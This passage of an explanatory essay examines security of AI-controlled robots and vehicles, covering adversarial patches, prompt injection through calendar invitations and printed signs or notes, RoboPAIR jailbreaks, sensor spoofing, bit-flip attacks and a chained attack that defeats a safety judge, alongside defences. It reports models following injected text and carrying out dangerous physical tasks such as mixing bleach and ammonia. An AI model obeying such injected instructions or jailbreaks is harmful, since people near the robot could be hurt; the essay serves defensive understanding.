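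*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors can grow in this way as a robot repeatedly observes and acts. It adds that robots often keep acting aggressively when uncertain, instead of slowing down or looking again. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that physical motion can amplify a failure before the system corrects it. Both papers survey many kinds of failure, so they don't show how a particular robot model would respond to a compromised motor.

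An investigator could also mistake the effect of the feedback for a fault in the weights, because a log of the model's outputs would show large commands in alternating directions.

### Authenticating messages between devices

Devices can authenticate their messages with the kind of secret-key code that NVIDIA added to its inference engine. Each message also needs a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine command and resend it later.

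A four-byte authentication code has about 4.3 billion possible values. A typical car's CAN bus carries roughly 4,000 messages a second, so an attacker who filled the bus with random guesses would get one false message accepted about every 12 days on average.

The main difficulty is fitting the code into old equipment. A classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data. The Jeep's steering message used four, so a four-byte code would fit, but its engine-speed message used all eight, so the code would have to go in a second message. Newer versions of CAN allow longer messages, but only if the controllers support them.

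Authentication also takes time. Suppose an old controller updates seven motors 1,000 times a second and needs 0.05 milliseconds to compute or check a code. Computing codes for seven commands and checking codes on seven measurements takes 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 milliseconds, which leaves 0.3 milliseconds of each cycle for everything else. Modern chips with built-in encryption hardware are much faster. Engineers also have to decide what the device does when a code is wrong, since a faulty counter could make it ignore a genuine brake command and cause an accident.

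Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate sender. In the Jeep, the second chip in the radio was designed to send CAN messages, so it would have held a valid key if those messages had been authenticated. The receiver would also have to check whether a radio is allowed to send steering commands. A simpler solution is to keep the radio off the bus that carries those commands, or to put a filter between the two.

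### Signed firmware and unique keys

Signed firmware would have made the Jeep attack much harder, but the attackers first needed the radio's open connection. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives only part of the explanation when it attributes the whole vulnerability to the missing signature check.

A signature also avoids the weakness in Unitree's updates, because the device holds only the public key. An attacker who takes a robot apart can read that key but can't use it to sign an altered update. The device should still reject old versions, since an attacker could otherwise install genuine firmware with a known flaw.

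Some old chips can't check signatures before they start, and a manufacturer that loses its secret key may be unable to update its devices. Signing also prevents owners from installing their own fixes. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that with Unitree's robots, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." In the short term, he recommended putting the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth. Neither step blocks the G1's remote control, which uses a separate radio.

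Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a single leak. Mayoral-Vilches found that one layer of encryption on the G1's configuration files used the same key in every robot, and his program found it in under 0.02 seconds. A second layer, tied to the individual robot's hardware, remained unbroken. To use unique keys, the manufacturer has to install them separately, keep a secure record of them and replace keys when parts change. Laflamme's attack shows that the service that hands out the keys needs protection too.

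A fix still has to reach devices that people already own. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners of the recalled vehicles a USB stick with new software. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), the company had fixed 38% of the vehicles by October 2015 and 80% by July 2016. About 282,000 vehicles still lacked the update a year after the recall.

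## Can an attacker cause harm without breaking any of the three parts?

The attacks described so far change, copy or bypass part of the system. An attacker can also cause harm by choosing the images, text or sound the model receives, while leaving the engine, the weights and the actuator alone. All three parts then work correctly, but the result is not what the operator wanted.

This is possible because the weights determine an output for every input, including inputs that nobody considered during training. A camera picture for OpenVLA has 150,528 numbers, and the 970,000 training demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of the pictures those numbers can form. A backdoor trigger works only if someone has planted it, but even an untampered model gives wrong outputs for some inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

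### Searching for a misleading picture

To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error:

best *δ* = the *δ* that maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is the correct output, *f* is the model and *L* measures the error. The list *δ* contains a change for each number in the picture, and *ε* is the largest change the attacker allows.

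Trying every possible *δ* would take far too long, so the attacker uses the gradient *g*. For small changes, the error grows by about

*g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + *g*₃*δ*₃ + …

The attacker therefore raises each number by *ε* if its gradient is positive and lowers it by *ε* if its gradient is negative. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1, *ε* is 2/255 and the gradients have an average size of 0.001. Changing one number adds about 0.000008 to the error, but changing all 150,528 adds about 1.2. If *L* is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, this increase reduces the probability from 84% to about 26%. Repeating the calculation in several smaller steps usually finds a more damaging change.

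A person wouldn't notice such a small change, but the camera's own noise would probably mask it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) similarly considers changes of up to 2/255 unlikely to affect a real robot. An attacker who can't edit the camera's output can instead print a patch, which covers only a small part of the picture but can contain any colours.

### Patches in front of real robot arms

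Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, considered an attacker who sees only the first *K* camera frames of a task. The attacker looks for

best *p* = the patch *p* that maximises *L*(*s*₁…*s*ₖ, *ŝ*₁…*ŝ*ₖ)

where *s* is the robot's state in each frame without the patch and *ŝ* its state with the patch. In practice, the search favours patches that shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path bend sharply. It takes less than a minute on a data-centre GPU.

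The researchers tested the attack on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. They printed a patch 18 cm square and mounted it in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. The attacker had grey-box access, which means they could query the model and use some of its internal values but could not change the weights or send commands. Anyone can get this access to OpenVLA by downloading it, but an attacker might need a stolen copy of a private model.

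The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers compared the patch with an empty space, so part of the effect could come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this in simulation. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a patch not designed to mislead it. With an adversarial patch, it failed every task if the attacker knew the weights and 79–86% of tasks if the attacker did not. An ordinary object can therefore disturb the model, but an adversarial design raises the failure rate much more.

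Most patches only make the robot fail, and it is harder for an attacker to choose what the robot does instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives an example with a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers held a printed patch in front of the camera, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

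Attackers need a different search for newer models that have no action tokens, because there are no token scores to change. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) searches for a patch that changes the final internal values of a model's action expert as much as possible, just before the model converts them into movements. The paper tests this search on five robot models and reports that the patch also works on models it was not designed for.

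There is less evidence on how well patches transfer between models on real hardware. *When Robots Obey the Patch* describes three trials on a real robot whose model the attacker could not inspect. All three failed, with the patch in a different place each time, but three trials are too few to estimate a success rate. According to the paper, a real robot also smooths its movements, which can partly compensate for wrong outputs.

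### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

In prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the operator had given them. The attack requires no gradients, and it works because the model receives the operator's instructions and everything else in one sequence. A chat template can label the parts, but as Ma and colleagues note, nothing strictly isolates them from each other.

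According to *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an attacker can either tamper with the task itself, for example through a compromised task queue, or put text where the robot will see it, such as on an appliance. The second route doesn't require access to any computer. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) adds speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other AI agents to these routes.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this method against Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's calendar and control devices in the home. The attacker needs only the user's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asks about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the title along with the rest of the calendar. In the researchers' demonstrations, the assistant then opened the windows of a flat and turned on the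 boiler.

An attacker can also delay the action. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a variant from the same research in which the hidden text was an instruction to wait until the user typed an everyday phrase such as "thank you". The assistant then opened a link that started a video call. A user would have little reason to connect the call with an invitation they had asked about earlier.

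Nassi and colleagues attacked the real commercial assistants, using only their own accounts, and recorded videos of 14 attacks. The videos show that the attacks could work, but not how often. Google learned of them in February 2025 and later added classifiers to detect injected instructions, stricter handling of links, and confirmation requests for sensitive actions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them working.

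### Signs that redirect robots and vehicles

A robot that can read may also follow instructions written on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for signs that make a vehicle's model give a command chosen by the attacker. The attacker knows the operator's prompt and can query the model, but doesn't know its weights. A second language model suggests short phrases and receives feedback on which ones worked. A search program then tries combinations of phrases and colours on a set of pictures, keeps the most successful signs and tests similar ones.

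The wording mattered more than the colours. When GPT-4o used a drone's pictures to choose a safe roof to land on, it chose the wrong one 73% of the time if the researchers had optimised both the wording and the colours. It did so 26% of the time with optimised wording in plain colours, and 6% of the time with poor wording in optimised colours.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them with a small robot car. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop, but the sign told it to keep going. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's command.

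| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

These figures count wrong commands issued in response to photographs from the car's camera, rather than collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a crash but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. In a separate simulation of a complete drone flight, a sign made the drone land on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

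Many attacks need no optimisation. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) printed 20 short notes and placed each on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models to plan the next movement. The arm didn't move. In 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27% of the time with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note, "Have a nice day!", never caused the errors the attacks were meant to produce.

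Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. Notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the robot's task. More detailed instructions did not always protect against the attack. Gemini followed the attacker's note 41% of the time when the task included a full sorting rule, but 21% when it named only a basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to replace.

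In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and followed it, unlike a model that mistakes a patch for something else. The paper attributes Qwen's low rate to inattention to text in the scene rather than better judgement. But Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about 20% of failed attacks, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. If it is the main reason, a larger or more noticeable note might work better.

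GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same signs. Neither study shows how often the signs would work on the models companies deploy now.

### Jailbreaks and robots that don't need one

In a jailbreak, the attacker talks to the model and phrases a harmful request so that the model carries it out despite being trained to refuse. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that when the model controls a robot, the attacker must also get it to produce a plan that the robot's software accepts and the robot can physically carry out.

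RoboPAIR, which Robey and colleagues presented in 2024, automated this. One language model writes a request, observes the target's response and rewrites the request over several rounds. A separate check makes sure that the resulting commands are valid for the particular robot. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RoboPAIR achieved a 100% success rate on three systems:

| System | Attacker's access |
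|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's language model for self-driving cars | Full access to the model |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner | Partial access |
| Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot using GPT-3.5 | Queries only |

The harmful actions included blocking an emergency exit and deliberately colliding with people. RoboPAIR showed that refusals in these early systems offered little protection, but the models it attacked are now old.

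An attacker can also make the request sound harmless. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes this as one of the methods in BadRobot, another early set of attacks. For example, "put the can on the burner" sounds like cooking but is dangerous if the can contains compressed air.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on that instruction and four other tasks: putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in water, mixing bleach with ammonia and stabbing a baby doll. The researchers used little or no adversarial wording. They compared what each model did when asked for written instructions with what the same model did when controlling a two-armed robot.

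The models refused 73% of the written requests. In simulation, where they saw camera pictures and chose the gripper's movements, they refused 19% of trials. Six of the models also controlled a real robot this way and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of them controlled its joint angles directly in another 252 trials and refused 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request but never refused on the real robot.

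Part of the problem was that models misidentified objects, with some describing the doll as a bag. But even when Sun and colleagues told the models in simulation what the objects were, the models refused only 18% of the time. The models also failed to apply what they knew about the hazards. They complied with the burner instruction in 174 real-robot runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although they cited these dangers when asked in writing.

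Stabbing a doll doesn't hurt anyone, so a model could reasonably agree to do it. The doll task alone is therefore weak evidence of danger, but the other four tasks don't have this problem. The study also used only one wording for each task, and a language model judged the simulated trials. Since the study did not test jailbreaks, it doesn't show how often RoboPAIR or a similar method would succeed against these models. But for many requests, an attacker who can give the robot instructions would not need a jailbreak.

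OpenVLA has no refusals to bypass, but an attacker can still attack it through the instructions it receives. Samarakoon and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues that adapted jailbreak methods to gain full control of robots with vision-language-action models.

### False lidar and satellite signals

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines sensor spoofing as manipulating the environment or the signals that a sensor measures, and contrasts it with adversarial examples, which it describes as changes to digital inputs. A printed adversarial patch doesn't fit this division well because it is a physical object. The two attacks are easier to distinguish by where the error occurs. A camera records a patch correctly and the model misinterprets it, whereas spoofing makes the measurement itself wrong, so even a perfect model would have false information.

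Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light. The sensor sends a pulse, waits for its reflection and calculates

distance = speed of light × waiting time / 2

A wall 60 metres away returns a sensor's light pulse after 400 nanoseconds. If an attacker shines a matching pulse into the sensor after only 100 nanoseconds, the sensor reports an object 15 metres away, and a vehicle might brake hard for something that doesn't exist. The attacker has to aim at the sensor and match its timing, which is difficult when the vehicle is moving.

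A GPS or other satellite-positioning receiver works out its distance from several satellites by measuring how long their signals take to arrive. With at least four satellites, it can calculate its position and correct its own clock. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore drown them out with stronger imitations. Shifting one signal by 100 nanoseconds changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 30 metres. By adjusting all the signals together, an attacker can make them consistent with a false position.

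Xing and colleagues cite a case in which someone hijacked a civilian drone with false GPS signals. This attack can work even if the drone's navigation software contains no learned model. OpenVLA is not vulnerable to lidar or GPS spoofing because its only sensor is a camera, but many vehicles and outdoor robots rely on lidar, satellite positioning or both.

### Training on attacks

A developer can include adversarial examples in the training data, which is called adversarial training. Instead of adjusting the weights *w* to reduce the error on ordinary inputs, training reduces the error on the worst change the developer can find:

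best *w* = the *w* that minimises Σ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

The sum is over all training examples, and the maximum is over the allowed changes *δ*. If finding the maximum takes ten search steps per example, and each step takes about as much computation as ordinary training on that example, training takes eleven times as long. OpenVLA's 14 days on 64 GPUs would become 154 days. A developer could shorten this by using the method only in a short final stage of training.

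Xing and colleagues call adversarial training promising but consider the problem unsolved. One difficulty is that the developer has to choose which changes to train on. A model trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 may still fail on a printed patch, and training on patches doesn't make it ignore written instructions.

### Filtering the input

Simple image filters barely weakened Wang and colleagues' patch. In simulation, the robot failed 81% of tasks with no filter, 79% after JPEG compression and 80% after blurring. The researchers had not designed the patch to survive these filters, so an attacker who did could presumably make the robot fail at least as often.

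Filtering text works better. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against their notes. The first was an instruction to the model to ignore text in the scene. The second gave the same model the picture, the task and the proposed plan in a separate request and asked whether the plan followed the task. The third used text recognition to find any writing in the picture and cover it with a plain colour. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

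| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction to ignore the notes sometimes failed completely, which the averages don't show. When the task included the sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time. Covering text stopped every attack, but a robot that does this can't read the labels on medicine or warehouse shelves. Burbano and colleagues make a similar objection for vehicles, which sometimes have to obey a road worker's sign.

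Samarakoon and colleagues used the same 20 notes with and without the defences, so a 0% success rate is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could look for lettering that the text recogniser misses but the model can still read. Burbano and colleagues' search method might be one way to find it, since it needs only the system's answers and so could also be used on a system with a defence. In one of their examples, a sign that had failed began to work after they changed only its colours.

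### Separating instructions from data

Telling a model to ignore text in the scene may fail because the model receives instructions and data in one sequence. It is stricter to let the surrounding software decide which sources can trigger an action. Google's confirmation requests do this in part, because text in a calendar invitation can no longer open a window without the user's agreement. Nassi and colleagues estimate that suitable defences would reduce the risk from their attacks to medium or lower, but users may get used to approving requests without reading them.

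A robot also can't ask an operator to approve six movements a second. The operator could approve whole tasks instead, but an injected instruction might change how the robot carries out an approved task.

The system could also accept instructions only from people whose identity it can verify. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household, where the system knows who is allowed to give orders. On a public street, a vehicle has to respond to strangers, so they argue that it must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that current models do not judge this reliably, even when the danger is visible on a label. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 trials and still tried to mix the liquids in 18 of them.

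### Cross-checking sensors

Comparing several sensors makes spoofing harder. If lidar reports an object 15 metres ahead but the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. A robot can also compare the movement reported by its satellite receiver with the movement measured at its wheels:

difference = |satellite movement − wheel movement|

The check raises an alarm if the robot's reported movement differs from its wheel measurements by more than a set limit. A sudden jump of 30 metres would be obvious, but an attacker who knows about the check can move the false position slowly. If the limit is 0.5 metres per second, a drift of 0.3 metres per second causes no alarm and puts the robot 18 metres off after a minute. Comparing the total movement over a longer period would reveal this drift sooner, but wheel measurements also accumulate errors. With an error of 2%, they are off by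 20 metres after a kilometre, so the operator can't set a very strict limit without causing false alarms.

The robot also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. Stopping is often the safest choice for a vehicle on the ground, but it gives an attacker an easy way to keep the vehicle from working. *AuthGuard-R* describes a similar attack on robots controlled by language models, in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted. A drone that stops in the air will eventually run out of battery, so it needs a way to land without the sensor it no longer trusts.

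## Does the three-part division hold up?

The three-part division leaves out cameras and other sensors, which an attacker can deceive without touching the engine, the weights or the actuator. It also has no single place for things that belong to more than one part, such as the constants that turn a model's output into centimetres, a computer that runs both the engine and the device controller, and the service that updates the whole robot.

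### The constants that turn outputs into centimetres

Most robot models don't work in centimetres. Before training, developers rescale the recorded movements to a common range so that one model can learn from different robots. When the model controls a robot, software reverses this step and converts the output into units that suit the particular machine, as *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) explains. *MVP-LAM* (2026) gives a common formula:

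movement = model output × *σ* + *μ*

Here *μ* is the average of that quantity in the training data and *σ* is its standard deviation. OpenVLA uses the two ends of a range instead, for the same purpose.

Suppose *σ* is 2 cm and *μ* is 0, so an output of 0.5 means a 1 cm movement. If an attacker changes *σ* to 10 cm, the same output means a 5 cm movement. If the attacker instead changes *μ* to 1 cm, 1 cm is added to every movement. The gripper then overshoots or keeps missing, as it did with the compromised device controller.

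Altered constants can be harder to detect than a compromised controller. A compromised controller makes the arm move differently from the logged command, so comparing commands with joint positions can expose it. With altered constants, the software commands 5 cm and the arm moves 5 cm, so that comparison shows no mismatch. Recomputing the command on a trusted engine that reads the same constants would also give 5 cm.

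These constants are hard to assign to one part. They come from training data, like the weights, but the engine applies them, and they have to suit a particular robot. *FAN* (2026) describes them as defining the coordinate system of the model's actions. *VLA Foundry* (2026) describes software for training robot models, which stores the constants in a small separate file beside each portion of the training data. A checksum of the weights in memory doesn't cover such a file, and a model signature covers the constants only if the developer included them in the model file.

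According to *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026), the software converts a model's output into physical commands using constants for a particular dataset or robot, so the same tokens can produce different commands. An attacker may therefore be able to change a robot's commands without altering any stored numbers, by making the software select another robot's constants.

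There seems to be no published attack on these constants, but the same fault can occur by accident. *FAN* points out that a developer who recalculates the constants while training a model on new tasks also changes the physical meaning of its outputs.

### One computer for the engine and the device controller

If the engine and the device controller run on separate computers, an attacker who takes over the engine can send the controller bad commands but can't rewrite its software without a further attack. Some robots run both on one computer, where an attacker who takes over the engine may need only higher privileges on the same machine to control the motors directly.

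Even without those privileges, the attacker can compete for the processor's time. Ma and colleagues cite an attack called Chronos, in which an ordinary program made drones and autonomous vehicles lose control without exploiting any software flaw. The program disturbed the timing of the software that processes sensor data and steers the machine.

If a controller corrects a robot arm's joint 1,000 times a second and another program occupies the processor for 30 milliseconds, the controller misses 30 corrections. If the tip of the arm is moving at 50 cm per second, it travels 1.5 cm uncorrected. Feng and colleagues warn that small delays like this can push a robot off course without triggering its fail-safes.

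An attacker might also cause the delay from outside. In the GRIEF experiments, repeating a single valid request kept a server's engine so busy that other users waited many seconds. If the engine shares a computer with the motor control software, such a request could presumably delay the motors too, unless the developer has reserved computing time for them. An investigator who finds no altered file or false message might then miss the cause, because every program did what its developers intended but did it too late.

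### A service that can replace all three parts

A robot's update service may be able to replace the robot's inference engine, weights and device-controller firmware. An attacker who takes over such a service needs one break-in instead of three, and can reach every robot it updates. The service usually runs on the manufacturer's servers, so a list of the robot's parts doesn't include it.

Feng and colleagues recommend signing updates, refusing old versions, testing each update in isolation or on a simulated robot, and checking afterwards what the robot is running. A signature doesn't help if the attacker also controls the signing key. A test might still reveal a crude change, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

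Feng and colleagues also note a gap in secure boot, the process in which each program checks the next one's signature as a computer starts. These checks usually end with the operating system. The robot loads its weights later, so the weights need a separate check.

Updates can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a developer trains new weights with a *σ* of 1 cm, but the robot keeps its old constant of 2 cm. Every movement is then twice as long as it should be. Both files are genuine and correctly signed, and each works with the matching version of the other.

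### What other divisions show

Feng and colleagues divide a robot and its supporting services into four layers. The physical layer contains sensors, actuators and power. The system layer contains the operating system, drivers and the software that passes messages between programs. The decision layer contains perception, planning, control and the models. The cloud and data layer contains training data, update services and shared information about many robots.

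Ma and colleagues instead use three layers, for perception, reasoning, and the planning and control of movement. They treat the physical surroundings, including people, as another part of the system.

The table shows roughly where each division places the things an investigator might have to check.

| Item | Three parts | Feng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | A part of its own | Split between the system and decision layers | Runs the models in any layer |
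| Weights | A part of its own | Decision layer | Spread over several layers |
| Camera | Not included | Physical layer | Supplies the perception layer |
| Messages between programs | Between the engine and the device controller | System layer | Between layers |
| Update service | Not included | Cloud and data layer | Not included |

The four layers make it easier to follow an attack that starts outside the robot. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an attacker adds a false demonstration to the training data, which creates a backdoor in the weights that a certain scene later triggers. The three-part division would cover only the backdoor. But the four layers don't separate the weights from the calculations that use them. An investigator who traces a fault to the decision layer still doesn't know whether someone altered the weights or installed an extension like AiSpy, and the two need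 different repairs.

Ma and colleagues divide a system into layers by what it has to accomplish at each stage, which helps when every file is intact but the robot misinterpreted its task. However, OpenVLA uses one set of weights to interpret the picture and the instruction and to choose the movement, so nobody can sign or replace its "reasoning layer" separately.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, developed an older division, the "AI stack", to explain how to build an AI system. It starts with computing power, which supports machine learning together with large amounts of data. Machine learning produces models of the world, and these support planning. In 2019 his colleague Shane Shaneman told a military conference that the stack also shows how to bring a system down, according to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. He compared it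 to a house of cards that collapses if someone disturbs any layer.

The stack draws attention to data and computing power, which the three-part division leaves out. But Shaneman's claim is too strong, because whether a disturbance matters depends on its size and location. Some of the bit flips that Lin and colleagues caused barely affected accuracy, and Souly and colleagues' smallest set of poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor. Shaneman also recommended constantly adjusting a model's weights so that an enemy can't study them. This would make the weights harder to check, because each adjustment would need a new signature and a new clean copy.

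None of these divisions is best for every purpose, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that theirs is. The three parts are easy to remember and correspond to things people can inspect. To cover the hard cases, though, an investigator has to add the sensors, the connections between parts, the constants and the update service, which makes the list nearly as long as the four-layer version.

### Can safe parts make an unsafe robot?

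Ma and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. They describe a robot in which one layer sets a goal, another plans a path to it and a third controls the motors. The result can be dangerous even if each layer finds the best solution to its own problem, because each passes on only part of its information. The planner receives the goal but not all the reasons for it, and the controller receives only a path.

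One of their examples is a robot that must quickly grasp a fragile glass. The numbers here are illustrative. A gripper presses on two sides of a glass with a force of *N* newtons each. If *c* describes the friction, *m* is the mass of the glass and *a* is the upward acceleration, the glass stays in the gripper only if

*m* × (9.8 + *a*) ≤ 2 × *c* × *N*

Suppose the glass weighs 0.3 kg and *c* is 0.4. The gripper's software limits *N* to 5 newtons because the glass is fragile, so friction can hold up to 4 newtons. The instruction includes "quickly", so the planner sets an acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which is within the arm's own limit. Lifting the glass then takes 0.3 × 15.8, or about 4.7 newtons, and it slips. Each limit is sensible on its own, but nobody checked them together. The same grip would have held the glass at a lower acceleration, such as 2 metres per second squared,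 and a grip of 8 newtons would have held it at 6.

One could reasonably describe the repair as fixing a planner that ignored friction, but that fault only becomes obvious after someone notices that the two limits interact. An attacker who understood the interaction could cause the failure by asking for more speed, without exceeding any single limit.

Some of Ma and colleagues' other evidence is less convincing. They cite tests in which language models produced plans that sounded sensible but included unstable placements or excessive speeds. Those tests show that one part, the planner, was bad at judging danger, not that safe parts became unsafe when combined.

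*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives another reason to test the whole robot. It argues that neither the number of flips needed to ruin an image classifier nor the size of the error in a single output predicts whether a robot will fail its task. A robot sees the effect of each movement and may then correct the error or make it worse, which testing the weights alone would not show.

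### Why a division by part is still useful

The three-part division gives investigators a place to start after an accident, even if safe parts don't guarantee a safe robot. They can compare the weights and the constants with clean copies, run the recorded inputs on a trusted engine, and compare the commands with movements measured by an independent camera. If the two engines' outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, the robot's engine is the likely cause. If the commands are right but the movement is wrong, investigators should examine the device controller and the actuator.

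If every part passes, the fault probably lies in the inputs, the timing or the way the parts fit together. The investigator can't be certain, because the supposedly clean copy of the weights may contain a backdoor, but they have far fewer possibilities to consider.

Ma and colleagues accept that dividing a system into layers makes faults easier to find. They describe SAFEL, a test method that divides an unsafe decision into smaller steps to show whether the model misunderstood its goal, wrongly predicted the effects of an action, or put its actions in a bad order. All of these mistakes could occur within a single set of weights, so once the three-part division has traced a fault to the weights, SAFEL can help a developer decide what to retrain.

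Dividing the system into parts also shows who can repair it. The developers of an inference engine can fix a memory error but can't retrain someone else's model. In the case of the glass, no supplier has a defective part to fix, so the company that combined the gripper with the planner has to add the missing check.

### An attack that crosses the parts

Dividing a system into three parts can also make attacks look more separate than they are. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on systems that combine several models with other software, describes a chain that runs from a prompt to the weights. An attacker injects instructions into a model's input, and these exploit a flaw in a software library. The exploit sets off a Rowhammer attack, in which repeated memory reads flip bits in the weights, and the model then misclassifies objects.

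This chain is a hypothetical example. If the model controls a robot, it has one more link, from the altered weights to a wrong movement. Researchers have demonstrated some of these links together and others only separately.

| Link | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| Injected text makes a model misuse software | Shown separately, as when Gemini opened a flat's windows |
| A flaw in the software lets an attacker run code | Shown separately, in several inference engines |
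| A program flips bits in GPU memory and the model gives wrong answers | Shown together on a real GPU by Lin and colleagues, for image classifiers |
| Altered weights make a robot fail its task | Shown together on a real robot, but with imitated bit flips |
| The whole chain, from injected text to wrong movement | Apparently not shown |

The evidence for the robot comes from *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, which reports what it describes as the first bit-flip attack on such a model. The attack calculates which bits to flip in 8-bit weights to push the robot's movements furthest in a consistent direction. The most damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers that generate actions. A real robot controlled by the model π0.5 failed all 20 trials, though the researchers imitated the effect of the flips instead of causing them in memory.

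The link between the software flaw and Rowhammer is the least convincing. Rowhammer requires reading one row of memory thousands of times in a very short time, so a flaw that only repeats some memory accesses would probably be too slow. If the flaw instead lets the attacker run code inside the engine, they can alter the weights or the outputs directly and don't need Rowhammer. The chain makes most sense if the attacker's code runs in a separate program that shares the GPU but has no access to the engine's memory.

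Several of the review's other chains combine attacks that researchers had published separately, and it discusses the newest ones only in principle. It argues that one attack can supply what another requires. For example, Guo and colleagues' attack on a model's answers requires a copy of the weights and a program running on the victim's computer. An attacker could steal the copy and use a flaw in the engine to start the program.

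*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same researchers, reports an attack on a language model with two protections in front of it. One rewrites each request to remove manipulative wording, and the other is a model that judges whether the request is safe. The attack uses a software flaw to bypass the rewriting and a bit flip to defeat the judge, so a jailbreak reaches the main model unchanged. The demonstration combines three kinds of attack, but the result is harmful text, and the main model's weights stay intact.

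### Who answers for each part

An engine's maintainers can repair its code, and a model's developer can retrain it. A device maker can fix firmware and protect the keys that control its robots. Operators decide which connections to expose, which model files to load and when to install an update. The owner of a cloud computer decides whether customers share a GPU and whether the GPU's error correction is on.

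The conversion constants are hard to assign to one of the three parts. A model's developer calculates them, but only the company that fits the model to a robot can test whether they suit that machine. Remote control creates a similar problem because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a cloud service may do the reasoning while the physical consequences occur where the robot is. They argue that computing the plan should not by itself give a cloud service authority to move a robot, and that tasks and updates need explicit permission and a record.

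European law places most duties on the seller of the finished system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Whether a robot counts as high-risk depends on its use and the product laws that apply to it.

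These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

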